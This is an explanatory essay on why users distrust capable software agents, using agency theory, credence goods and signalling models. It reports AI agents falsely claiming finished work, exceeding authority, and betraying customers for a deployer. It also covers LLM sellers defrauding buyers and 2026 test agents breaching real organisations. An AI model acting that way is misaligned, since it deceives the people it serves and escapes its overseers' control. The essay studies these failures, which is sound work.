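# Why people distrust software agents that outperform them

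## What it means to delegate to a software agent and to distrust it

A software agent is a program that acts for a user, such as by booking a trip, buying goods or investing savings, rather than only giving information. People often refuse to let such programs act, even when the programs do the job better than they do. For example, a traveller's booking agent may consistently find cheaper fares than she can. She agrees that its fares are better, but she books on the airline's site herself because she will not let the agent pay. This may waste her time and money, but it may also protect her from risks that a comparison of fares leaves out.

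Concerns about delegating to software agents predate the current generation of AI. *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997) described programs that would reserve hotels and arrange transport without human intervention. Norman wanted users to be assured that no agent would take an expensive action without explicit permission, and that they could trace and undo what it had done. He also thought the public's low confidence in automation was justified, given how often large computer systems had failed. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, 2017) cites work from 2008 in which users were much more reluctant to trust an intelligent system with important changes, and gives a credit card purchase as an example.

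### Advice, recommendation and delegation

A program gives advice when it supplies information and leaves the weighing to the user, for example by saying that fares on a route tend to rise in the last three weeks before departure. It makes a recommendation when it names an option, such as the 9:40 on Friday. Delegation means letting another party make and carry out the decision, as when the program books the 9:40 and the traveller learns of it when the ticket arrives. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that responsibility and accountability, which are harder to transfer, have to move along with the authority.

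A user can reject a bad recommendation before it does any harm, but a bad delegated decision has usually taken effect by the time the user hears of it. How much this matters depends on the task, especially on two of the properties that Tomašev and colleagues list. Verifiability is how much effort and expense it takes to check the outcome. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects, and their examples of irreversible acts include executing a financial trade and sending an email to an outsider. A plane ticket is easy to verify, since the date, airport and price appear on one screen, but it is often hard to reverse. Checking it before payment takes little effort, while checking it afterward may be too late to help.

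The user also hands over discretion, whether or not she means to. "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday" leaves open which airport to use, how long a layover to allow, and whether to accept a nonrefundable ticket. Mittal and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because people give agents short instructions in ordinary language that do not specify how to do the work. An agent can also start acting when the user wants it only to recommend. One user in their data wanted only advice, but the agent began rewriting the document.

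People delegate despite all this. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, in which users delegated a task to the agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. Delegation may have taken hold early in programming partly because programmers can test code and roll it back.

### Trust, reliance and distrust

Trust here means the user's belief that the agent will do the job well and in her interest, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent's output determine what happens. Either can easily occur without the other. An employee may think poorly of the company's booking tool but rely on it because the company allows no other. A person who enjoys hunting for fares may trust an agent completely and never use it. A user distrusts an agent only when she expects it to harm her or be disloyal, so someone who has never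 heard of a program neither trusts nor distrusts it. A refusal to delegate is therefore not by itself evidence of distrust, and surveys and experiments that treat it as such can mislead.

Good experiments measure belief and behaviour separately. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well business-school students had done, and offered a dollar for each of ten predictions that came close enough to the truth. Participants had to choose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine their whole bonus, which measured reliance. They also rated their confidence in the model from 1 to 5, which is closer to a measure of trust. Yuksel and colleagues likewise collected both ratings and behaviour, in a question-and-answer task where animated assistants of varying accuracy and attractiveness offered suggestions. Attractiveness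 appeared to affect how much people said they trusted an assistant at least as much as accuracy did. This is a reason for caution about trust ratings in general, since an assistant's attractiveness is no evidence that its answers are right.

The standard account of what trust should rest on comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) names three grounds for judging another party trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain, benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do the truster good, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. The paper defines trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable, which falls between judging someone trustworthy and acting on that judgment. The model was made for people, so it needs some adaptation for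 software. Whether or not software can want anything, the practical counterpart of benevolence is whose interests the design serves, the user's or a seller's. The counterpart of integrity is whether the agent stays within the budget and reports truthfully what it did.

The claim that an agent "outperforms humans" concerns only ability, one of these three grounds. An agent could be the best in the world at finding fares and still favour the airline that pays its maker, so a traveller could consistently believe in its skill and refuse to give it her card. Warranted trust matches both the agent's competence and its loyalty, and therefore needs evidence about both. Tomašev and colleagues use a narrower standard, which they call trust calibration and which matches trust only to the agent's true capabilities.

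Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, had described the same division a year before Mayer and colleagues published, in a 1994 article on agents that reduce work and information overload. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of course notes on the article, lists her two problems as competence and trust. Competence was the problem of how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help, with what, and how. Trust was the problem of guaranteeing that the user "feels comfortable delegating tasks to an agent". Her solution to both was an agent that starts out knowing little and learns from watching the user, from feedback, from instructions and from other agents. The reasoning is that a user who has seen the agent learn has some idea of what it can do, whereas a user who receives a finished expert program from a stranger may not know its limits.

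She described the trust problem in terms of comfort, but people can feel comfortable with an agent that doesn't deserve their trust. In a 1995 remark that Elon University reprints, she acknowledged that anyone who delegates, to a human or to a program, gives up some accuracy. The same year, she foresaw disputes over who is responsible when an agent buys something its user does not want. Rogers returned to that worry with her three decades later in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*

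Users are not very good at judging an agent on the three grounds separately from their own luck. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed experiments in which a simulated robot scouted buildings and advised a human partner on whether to wear protective gear. The experimenters had scripted the robot's readings in advance, so partners of the same robot fared differently only because of their own choices to follow or ignore it. Those who chose better nevertheless rated the robot as kinder and more principled. In the first experiment, with 199 participants in these analyses, each additional ten percentage points of correct choices was associated with ratings about 0.3 points higher for benevolence and 0.2 points higher for integrity on a seven-point scale, after controlling for the robot's version and how often people followed it. The same analysis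 found no clear link for ability, but only 78 people had completed those questions. The correlations are modest, but some of what users report as an agent's disloyalty may be disappointment with the outcome.

### What "outperform" means

The puzzle about distrust began with psychologists' comparisons of two ways to make predictions from facts about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call them the clinical method, in which a human judge thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with others, and the mechanical method, which applies a formal procedure such as an equation. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such comparisons, on outcomes that included academic performance and parole violations. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, the formulas beat the human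 judges. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour, 136 of them by Dietvorst and colleagues' count, and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average.

Yet experts and laypeople still preferred human forecasts, a pattern Dietvorst and colleagues named algorithm aversion. Refusing a formula that is better and costs no more looks like a mistake.

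That verdict is mostly fair for forecasting, but the ten percent figure is an average over many tasks. Grove and colleagues found that the mechanical method won substantially in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A person who knows only that "algorithms do better" does not know whether they do much better at her own task.

A second limit, which matters more for agents, is that these comparisons concerned ability almost entirely, and hardly touched on benevolence or integrity. A formula that predicts parole violations earns no commission on parole, doesn't spend the judge's money, and doesn't act while the judge is out of the room, though whoever builds it may have interests too. Applying the verdict to a program with a credit card assumes that there is no reason to distrust the program's benevolence or integrity.

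"Outperform" therefore means to do better on average at a measured task. An agent can do that and still make rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose the traveller's agent saves her $40 on each of 49 trips, but on the fiftieth it books the wrong date on a $900 ticket that she cannot return. Over the 50 trips she comes out $1,060 ahead, or about $21 a trip, so the agent outperforms her and avoiding it altogether would be a mistake. But if she lets it search and then checks the date before paying, she keeps about $39 a trip. Refusing to let it pay saves her $18 a trip, which is well worth a minute's work. If the agent made that error once in 5,000 trips, the same check would save her only 18 cents a trip, which is less than a minute of her time is worth.

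So the answer depends on how severe and how frequent the rare bad outcomes are, and an average score does not show either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and some catastrophic.

An agent is less likely to complete a series of tasks without failing than to complete a single one. A 50% success rate is impressive on a hard task, but if failures are independent, an agent with that rate will complete three such tasks in a row only one time in eight. At 90% per task, it will complete ten in a row about 35% of the time. For a 90% chance of ten bookings without an error, the traveller needs an agent that succeeds on about 99% of them.

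Two agents with the same score can also differ greatly in how safe they are to use. One might handle every direct flight correctly and fail on every trip with a connection, while another fails at random on half of all trips. A user can learn to work with the first agent because its failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as separate from capability, and asks, among other things, whether an agent behaves the same way across repeated runs under identical conditions and whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. On this account, improving an agent's capability does not automatically improve its reliability.

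The most recent evidence on how agents fail their users comes from Mittal and colleagues. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents that Reddit users had written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model, which they had checked against human annotators, to pick out 6,623 accounts of failure. They left out cases where the agent simply could not do the task. What remains is misconduct of a sort, and it is varied:

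| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Acted on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |

The table gives shares of complaints, and people who post complaints are not a random sample, so it does not show how often agents fail. It does show that users can have reason to be cautious even when a program is capable of the work. Falsely reporting that a task is finished is a failure of integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, and a benchmark that scores only the final result may miss cases where an agent exceeds its authority. Mittal and colleagues cite a separate study in which users often regretted delegating when an agent went beyond what they had authorised,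 even though the final output counted as a success.

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also showed written scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people judging each type. Fifteen of 17 had encountered an agent that deferred to their opinion against the evidence, while only one of 14 had known an agent to expose private information. Participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, and they reported fewer encounters with the kinds that are hard to notice. Some failures may therefore seem rare only because users didn't notice them. A traveller cannot conclude from her good experiences alone that an agent is safe with her card.

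Her position, her psychology, or both could explain why she keeps it to herself. The agent may serve someone else, such as an airline or a hotel chain that is paying it, and she may be unable to check what it tells her or what it does. She may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, want the final say for its own sake, or find a machine that seems to have a mind unsettling.

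## The principal-agent problem when the agent is the more competent party

Economists would call the traveller a principal, the party for whom someone else acts, and the booking program her agent. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent with its own aims and better information to act in the principal's interest.

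Jensen and Meckling wrote about company managers, who run a business with the shareholders' money. They opened with a passage in which Adam Smith, without questioning directors' ability, doubted that they would watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Shareholders hire managers because managers usually know the business much better than they do, but the same gap in knowledge makes it hard for shareholders to tell whom the managers are working for.

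### Where agency costs come from

The problem starts with a difference in aims. The traveller wants the cheapest tolerable flight, while the agent's maker may want her to fly with a particular airline. This would do little harm if she could see every bad choice and reject it. But the agent may have hidden information, such as a cheaper fare that it found and left off its list, or take hidden action, such as searching two sites instead of the promised twenty. If the aims coincide, hidden information and hidden action are harmless, and the traveller only gains from the agent knowing more than she does.

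A principal can reduce the problem by monitoring the agent. Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" broadly to cover budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as observation. The traveller monitors her agent when she caps its spending or reads its log. The agent's side can also spend money to reassure the principal, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. For example, a developer might guarantee refunds for wrong bookings. Some harm usually remains, because monitoring everything would cost too much. The residual loss is the money value of the difference between the agent's decisions and those that would have been best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

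Delegating can still be worthwhile despite these problems. Jensen and Meckling wanted to explain, among other things, why people keep buying shares in companies whose managers do not maximise the companies' value. Shareholders accept the agency costs because they would do worse running the business themselves. A user likewise has to weigh the agency costs against the value of the agent's skill.

An agent's superior skill makes its work harder to monitor. To check whether a program picked the best of 400 fares, a traveller must either repeat the search, which uses up the time she meant to save, or trust the program's own summary.

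### Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

For some services, checking afterwards does not help either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe credence goods, where an expert knows more about the quality a customer needs than the customer does. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the owner can see that the car runs, but not that a far cheaper repair would have fixed it.

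An expert can cheat a less informed customer by undertreating (selling a cheap remedy that does not solve the problem), overtreating (selling an expensive remedy when a cheap one would do), or overcharging (doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one). Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

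A plane ticket is partly a credence good. The traveller can see the price and the date, but she may never learn that the agent passed over an equally good flight that cost $60 less. An investment portfolio is a much purer case, because it can have a good or bad year whether it is managed well or poorly.

The laboratory market that economists use to study credence goods shows how costly this problem can be. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), each buyer has a big or small problem with equal probability, and a solution is worth 10 to her. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Sellers post their prices in advance and always diagnose buyers correctly.

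Suppose the buyer can't observe which treatment she gets and has no claim if it fails. A selfish seller then always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of its two prices, p. The buyer expects this. The cheap treatment solves her problem half the time, so buying is worth 5 − p to her, and she buys only if p is 3 or less (prices are whole numbers). Competition pushes p down to 3, at which the buyer earns 2 and the seller 1. Now suppose the law requires sellers to solve the problem. Competition leads to a price of 5, the buyer earns 5 for certain, and the seller still earns 1 on average. Together, a buyer and seller earn 6 under liability and 3 without it. Half of the value is lost even though every seller diagnoses perfectly, so the loss isn't caused by a lack of skill.

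In theory, letting buyers verify which treatment they received should work as well as liability. Sellers would then have to charge for the treatment they gave, and a seller could advertise its honesty by setting prices that earn the same profit on both treatments. But in an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, found that liability had a crucial effect on efficiency and verifiability only a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation had little influence.

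For software, verifiability corresponds roughly to a log of what the agent did, and liability to a rule that somebody must pay for its failures. If the experiment is any guide, the traveller should care more about who refunds her than about how detailed the log is. But the rules on who pays are unsettled. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that few legal regimes hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that a human agent's employer is normally liable only for acts within the agent's authority. Both principles make it hard to hold anyone liable when an AI agent oversteps its instructions in an unforeseen way.

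### How much disloyalty a better agent can make up for

An invented example shows how skill and loyalty trade off. A task is worth 100 to a user if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If she does it herself, she succeeds 80% of the time and spends effort worth 10, so she gains 70 on average. An agent succeeds 95% of the time and charges 2. If the agent were certain to be loyal, she would gain 93 on average by delegating, so she should delegate.

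Suppose instead that with probability k the agent serves some other interest, in which case the user gets nothing from the task and loses a further 50. Delegating is then worth

(1 − k) × 95 − 50k − 2 = 93 − 145k,

which is more than 70 only if k is below 23/145, or about 16%.

If the developer releases a version that never makes a mistake, delegating is worth 98 − 150k, and the limit on k rises by only three percentage points, to 28/150, or about 19%. If the user also gives this version access to more of her money, so that a disloyal act costs her 100, the limit drops to 28/200, or 14%. She should then tolerate less risk of disloyalty than she did with the original, even though the new version is better at the job. The possible loss can keep growing after accuracy has reached 100%.

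These limits rest on the assumption that a disloyal agent delivers nothing. That fits an agent that spends the user's money on something she can't use. It does not fit an agent that books a perfectly good flight at an inflated price, since she still gets to Lisbon. If the agent always completes the task as well as before and the extra loss is the only harm, the limits are much higher:

| Agent's accuracy | Loss from a disloyal act | Limit on k if the user gets nothing else | Limit on k if the task still gets done |
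|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 16% | 46% |
| 100% | 50 | 19% | 56% |
| 100% | 100 | 14% | 28% |

The right-hand column gives the traveller reason to be less suspicious. If the agent completes the task and its disloyalty costs her less than 23, she is better off delegating to the 95% agent even if it is disloyal every time. Someone who refuses a much better booking program because it nudges her towards slightly more expensive hotels is probably making a mistake.

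Monitoring also affects whether delegation is worthwhile. Take the 95% agent in the harsher case and let k be 25%. Unchecked delegation is worth about 57, so the user should do the task herself. Now suppose a check costs 5 and reveals every disloyal choice before it takes effect, and she does the task herself whenever it reveals one. Delegating with the check is worth about 82. Compared with a loyal agent worth 93, agency costs have fallen from 36 to 11. But if the check catches only half of the disloyal choices, delegating is worth about 67, and she is again better off doing the task herself. Credence goods pose this problem because the checks a layperson can make catch very little.

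The user also has to guess k, and she loses out if her guess is too high or too low. If she believes k is 30% when it is really 2%, she refuses an agent worth 90 and gives up 20 per task. If she believes k is 2% when it is really 30%, she delegates, gets about 50, and again loses about 20. An accuracy score doesn't help her, because it contains no information about k.

### The developer's aims and the model's

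A software agent can end up serving interests other than its user's in two ways. The developer may deliberately design the product to serve its own commercial aims, such as earning commissions or keeping people on the service. Training can also give the model aims that nobody intended.

Hadfield and Koh use an idea from contract theory to explain the gap between what a developer intends and what a model does. No employment contract can list what the employee should do in every situation, so every contract is incomplete. The rewards that developers use to train models are incomplete in the same way, and the models fill in the rest somehow. As a result, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues that trained a model to write code with security holes. The model then suggested that a user who was having trouble with a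 spouse hire an assassin, which the original model had not done and nobody had trained it to do.

A milder version can arise from how developers measure success. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model an AI consultant whose reward depends on its conversation with the user and not on how things turn out for her. A developer that rewards answers for seeming helpful may get a consultant that dwells on a product's surprising features, because surprising information seems useful at the time. Immorlica et al. show that a rational user can gain nothing from such a consultant even though everything it tells her is true. They suggest that collecting ratings after the user has seen the results could avoid this distortion.

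Suspicious users can also make their own results worse. In another of their examples, the designer builds in a penalty that steers the agent away from certain options, and the user exaggerates her preferences to compensate. A traveller who thinks the program avoids budget airlines might tell it that only price matters. Exaggerating can work well if she knows what flights exist. If she doesn't, she may end up with two layovers and a 5 a.m. departure.

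Incidents at AI companies in 2026 showed that a model's actions can be hidden even from its developer. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. These agents were doing hacking exercises, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent overspends. But the developers did not know at the time what their agents were doing, even though they had far better access to the agents' records than any customer has.

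The gap between user and developer and the gap between developer and model need different remedies. A subscription without advertising brings the developer's interests closer to the user's, but it doesn't stop training from producing behavior the developer didn't intend. Better training gives the developer firmer control over the model, but this helps the user only as far as the developer's interests match hers. A developer that takes money from airlines can use even perfect control of its model to steer her toward their flights.

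A principal has old and fairly effective tools for managing a human agent. A travel agent works for pay, fears losing the client, wants a good reputation, and may owe the client a legal duty of loyalty. A model earns no wage, and if the traveller cancels her subscription, the same model goes on serving everyone else. Immorlica and colleagues contrast a human consultant, who hopes the whole project succeeds because it will look good on a resume, with an AI consultant that has no stake in anything beyond the conversation. Reputation requires a record tied to a particular agent, and Hadfield and Koh note that the identity and registration systems that make this possible for people and firms do not yet exist for AI agents.

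A dissatisfied user can therefore affect the model only through the developer, which loses revenue and may retrain or replace it. This should work quite well for faults that customers notice. It may even work better than it does with people, since one journalist who catches a popular model cheating can damage the developer's business with millions of users at once. It can't do much about faults that customers never discover, such as booking a flight when a cheaper one was available.

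Hadfield and Koh observe that most humans dislike work, while designers can in principle build AI agents with no inclination to shirk. This gives software a clear advantage over people, because shirking is a large part of what employers pay to monitor. A user who worries that her booking program will shirk is worrying about the wrong thing.

### Whether the problem gets worse as agents get smarter

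The economist Robin Hanson has argued that agency theory gives no reason to expect smarter agents to cause more trouble. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which people train AI systems to hit measurable targets, those targets diverge from what people want, and humans slowly lose influence over events. Hanson saw this as a familiar agency problem. Economists measure the severity of such problems by agency rents, the extra benefit an agent can extract because the principal cannot observe it well. These rents are usually modest in economists' models, even though the agents in them are typically perfectly rational and so already reason as well as anyone could. Hanson argued that if intelligence were dangerous in itself, the danger should have appeared in these models.

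He added that only some private information causes trouble, mainly information about an agent's ability and effort, and he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage a fortune and would not obviously do worse by hiring a smarter manager.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson found little evidence either way on whether more capable agents extract unusually high rents. Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually high rents. He thought AI systems could collect ordinary rents, use them to build influence, and do the serious damage later, outside any delegated task. Agency theory covers how much an agent can extract from a task, but not what it does with those rents afterward.

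Carlier and Davidson's more general objection is that economists have hardly studied agents who reason better than their principals. In the models, both are perfectly rational. After a long search that included asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes to the models' assumptions can also reverse the results, and most of the models assume that courts will enforce the contract.

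They also found that nearly all of the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chooses. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist they consulted, described a principal who rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide and thinks of only one way to do it. If the agent knows another way that would kill everyone, she has given it an incentive to use it. Garrett said that economists may neglect such cases because the conclusion is so immediate, and that their silence does not prove that such cases cannot happen.

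Hanson is right that nobody has shown that intelligence by itself makes agents less loyal. But the modest losses in the models are weak reassurance for the traveller. A principal in a standard model understands her position and can turn the agent down, so on average she never does worse by delegating than by acting alone. Because her ability to refuse helps keep the losses small, those losses would be an odd reason for her to stop refusing.

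The literature identifies conditions that make agency problems larger or smaller, which are more useful to the principal than the general dispute. According to Carlier and Davidson, rents rise when the task is complex and opaque and fall when several similar agents compete for the job. Greater ability could raise or lower rents. Developers can copy software cheaply, which helps competition, but people hand more complicated jobs to more capable agents, so the jobs become harder to check even if the agents are no less loyal.

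Christiano also replied to Hanson that a gap in intelligence works much like a gap in information, because the principal fails to work out things she could have deduced. The Swiss figures on surgery fit this. The same surgeons presumably operate on physicians and on everybody else, and the patients who understand less have more operations. The comparison is loose, because physicians may differ from other people in their health or attitude to surgery. The figures also don't imply that laypeople should avoid surgeons, since a wider gap can make the principal lose more to the agent and still leave her better off for having hired one. Hanson's example of the child suggests roughly the same thing.

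### What happened when researchers gave models divided loyalties

In an early experiment on the principal-agent problem in language models, Phelps and Ranson (2023, *Of Models and Tin Men*) told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a shopping assistant in the customer's best interests. The same instructions described the assistant as a representative of Shell Oil, deeply committed to the company's profits and sceptical about climate change. A customer with $50,000 to spend said she would very much prefer an electric car but was open to others. The assistant had to buy either a Tesla for $40,000 or a petrol-driven Porsche for $50,000. The researchers also varied whether Shell, the customer, both or neither would read the assistant's explanation.

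GPT-4 bought the Porsche every time in seven of the eight combinations of settings, and 77% of the time in the eighth. GPT-3.5 bought it in 62% to 77% of trials when Shell would read the explanation, and almost never when Shell would not. In a control version, the assistant represented OpenAI, and the customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models chose the comedy in every recorded case.

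Phelps and Ranson took GPT-3.5's behaviour as a hopeful sign for rules that promote transparency, but their figures give this little support. The assistant became less loyal to the customer when the company could read its explanation. Whether the customer could read it made no consistent difference.

The experiment is also only weak evidence that smarter models are more disloyal. The researchers wrote the rival loyalty into the instructions, at much greater length than the duty to the customer, and the more capable model followed those instructions more faithfully. This illustrates the gap between user and developer well, because a model that obeys its deployer more reliably is worse for the customer whenever the deployer's interests conflict with hers. But the experiment can't show whether a model would act against a customer without such instructions.

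Later experiments came closer to testing that, using the credence goods market. Erlei had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, play both sellers and buyers. Even when he gave the sellers no objective, they tried to cheat. When neither liability nor verifiability protected the buyers, none entered the market. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran some markets for 16 rounds. Sellers with no stated objective again cheated when they could, and continued to do so in later rounds. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. Telling the sellers to care about fairness, or about the combined earnings of both sides, almost eliminated the fraud.

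In these markets, the models' honesty towards buyers depended heavily on a sentence in their instructions. The models were playing sellers, who earn the most by cheating, so the results do not show that a buyer's own agent would betray her. Her agent could still serve her badly, though. GPT-5.1 buyers focused on low prices and ignored what the profit margins revealed about the sellers' incentives, which left them open to exploitation.

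Erlei also had human buyers deal with Claude sellers. Without liability, people were less willing to buy from the AI sellers than from human ones. Their caution was generally justified, because the AI sellers earned more than human sellers and the buyers earned less. The only exception was when buyers could verify the treatment and Claude had seen data from earlier human markets. Its prices then attracted more buyers, and it undertreated them on a large scale.

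In a final set of markets, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. Many instructed it to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the objective, these sellers took most of the business, and the markets became more efficient than the purely human ones. When buyers could not see it, the gains disappeared. A human expert cannot show his motives this way, so an agent with a visible objective could deserve more trust than a person in the same job. But the buyers in the experiment could rely on what they saw because Erlei controlled the display. A developer can announce any objective, and unless somebody can verify it, the announcement is what economists call cheap talk, a message that a party with its own interests can send freely whether or not it is true.

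## Whether a user can believe what an agent says about its own ability

A user who can't judge an agent's skill can ask it how likely it is to succeed. The answer is usually cheap talk too, but it can still be informative. A friend who says which café she is waiting in has no reason to lie, so her listener can believe her. What a listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how to work this out.

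### How a conflict of interest makes messages vaguer

In their model, a sender knows a fact, called the state, and sends a message about it. A receiver who doesn't know the state then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose the traveller is deciding what share of this year's trips to hand to her booking agent. The state θ is the share that would be best for her, given how good the agent is. The agent knows θ, while she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her loss is the squared distance between the share she chooses and θ. The agent earns a fee on each trip, so its best outcome is for her to choose θ + b, where the bias b measures the conflict of interest. Its loss is the squared distance between her choice and θ + b.

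Suppose the agent wants a share that is b = 0.05 higher than the one that is best for the user, and she takes its figure at face value. If the best share for her is 0.40, the agent will say 0.45. Once she expects this, she will subtract 0.05, so the agent will say 0.50, and she soon learns nothing from precise figures. Broad categories can still be informative, because the agent can then exaggerate only by moving up at least one whole category, which may give it a larger share than it wants.

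To find the categories, divide the range at boundaries θ₁, θ₂ and so on. When the traveller hears a category, her best response is its midpoint. An agent whose θ lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the categories on either side, or agents near the boundary would misreport. Its preferred share, θ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, simplifies this condition to

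θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 in this example. Three categories fit between 0 and 1, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth does not fit, because the widths would add up to at least 1.2. The traveller responds to "low", "middle" and "high" with shares of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An agent whose θ is 0.10 would like her to choose 0.15, which is closer to 0.07 than to 0.30, so it truthfully says "low".

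The "high" category covers more than half of the range, while "low" covers about an eighth. A user therefore learns more from an agent that seeks more work when it reports low ability than when it reports high ability.

As b grows, fewer categories fit. Once b reaches 0.25, the lower of two categories would have no width, so messages carry no information, an outcome economists call babbling.

| Bias b | Most categories possible | Share of the user's expected squared error that the messages remove |
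|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

The agent knows θ perfectly in every row. Its knowledge helps the user less as their interests diverge, and making it better informed would not help her. She is therefore not wrong to ignore what a heavily biased agent says about itself, but she loses a lot of good information if she does the same with a slightly biased one.

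Distrust can also sustain itself. Wolitzky notes that babbling is always a possible outcome, however small the bias. If the traveller ignores every message, the agent has no reason to make its messages informative, and she is then right to ignore them. With squared losses, both sides prefer the more informative outcome, so even a biased developer can gain from being believable.

The conflict is more severe when the user is deciding only whether to hire the agent, and the agent benefits from being hired whatever its chances of success. It will always say whatever makes hiring more likely, so the user learns nothing from what it says. The agent may still be able to make a credible comparison. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and cares only about making a sale. Saying truthfully which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to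 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie because it earns the same from either. The traveller might likewise learn little by asking whether the agent can handle a three-city tour, but more by asking whether it would do better with the tour or with a weekend in Lisbon. This depends on the agent being indifferent between the two jobs, since a slightly higher fee for the tour could be enough to determine its answer.

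### An agent that gets paid only if the user hires it

In practice, some agents may be honest, and a user can return to one that served her well. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models both features. The user has separate doubts about the agent's honesty and its ability. She can do each task herself, which always works but takes effort e, or pay the agent a fee c that is less than e. Success is worth r to her. The agent privately learns its chance of success and reports it as high or low. It earns the fee, and the user sees how well it does, only if she hires it.

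A user gains r from a correctly completed task, and she can either do it herself with effort worth e or pay an agent a fee of c. If the agent's chance of success is p, hiring it is worth rp − c and doing the task herself is worth r − e, so she should hire it when p is above 1 − (e − c)/r. For example, if a correct booking is worth $100, booking it herself takes $50 worth of time and the agent charges $10, the threshold is 60%. Arghal and colleagues used these proportions in their experiments. They set the agent's chance of success at 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. In their setup, 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent and 20% for a less able one. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees.

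On the last task that a user and an agent will do together, a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so it will always give a high report if that gets it hired. A high report can therefore come from any agent with an easy task or from a strategic agent with a hard one. Suppose the user thinks the agent is as likely to be able as not, and only 30% likely to be honest. A high report then implies a 56% chance of success, which is below her threshold for hiring it, so she won't hire it whatever it reports. Arghal and colleagues call this region distrust. If she instead thinks the agent is 50% likely to be honest, the same report implies a 62% chance, and she hires it. Under this conditional trust, she still does the task herself after a low report, which only an honest agent would give.

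Blind trust, where a user hires an agent whatever it reports, requires the agent to have a very good reputation for ability. If she is 90% sure that the agent is able, she expects it to succeed 67% of the time before it has said anything, and she may trust it blindly. She does so only if she isn't too sure of its honesty, because otherwise a low report would be a good reason to do the task herself.

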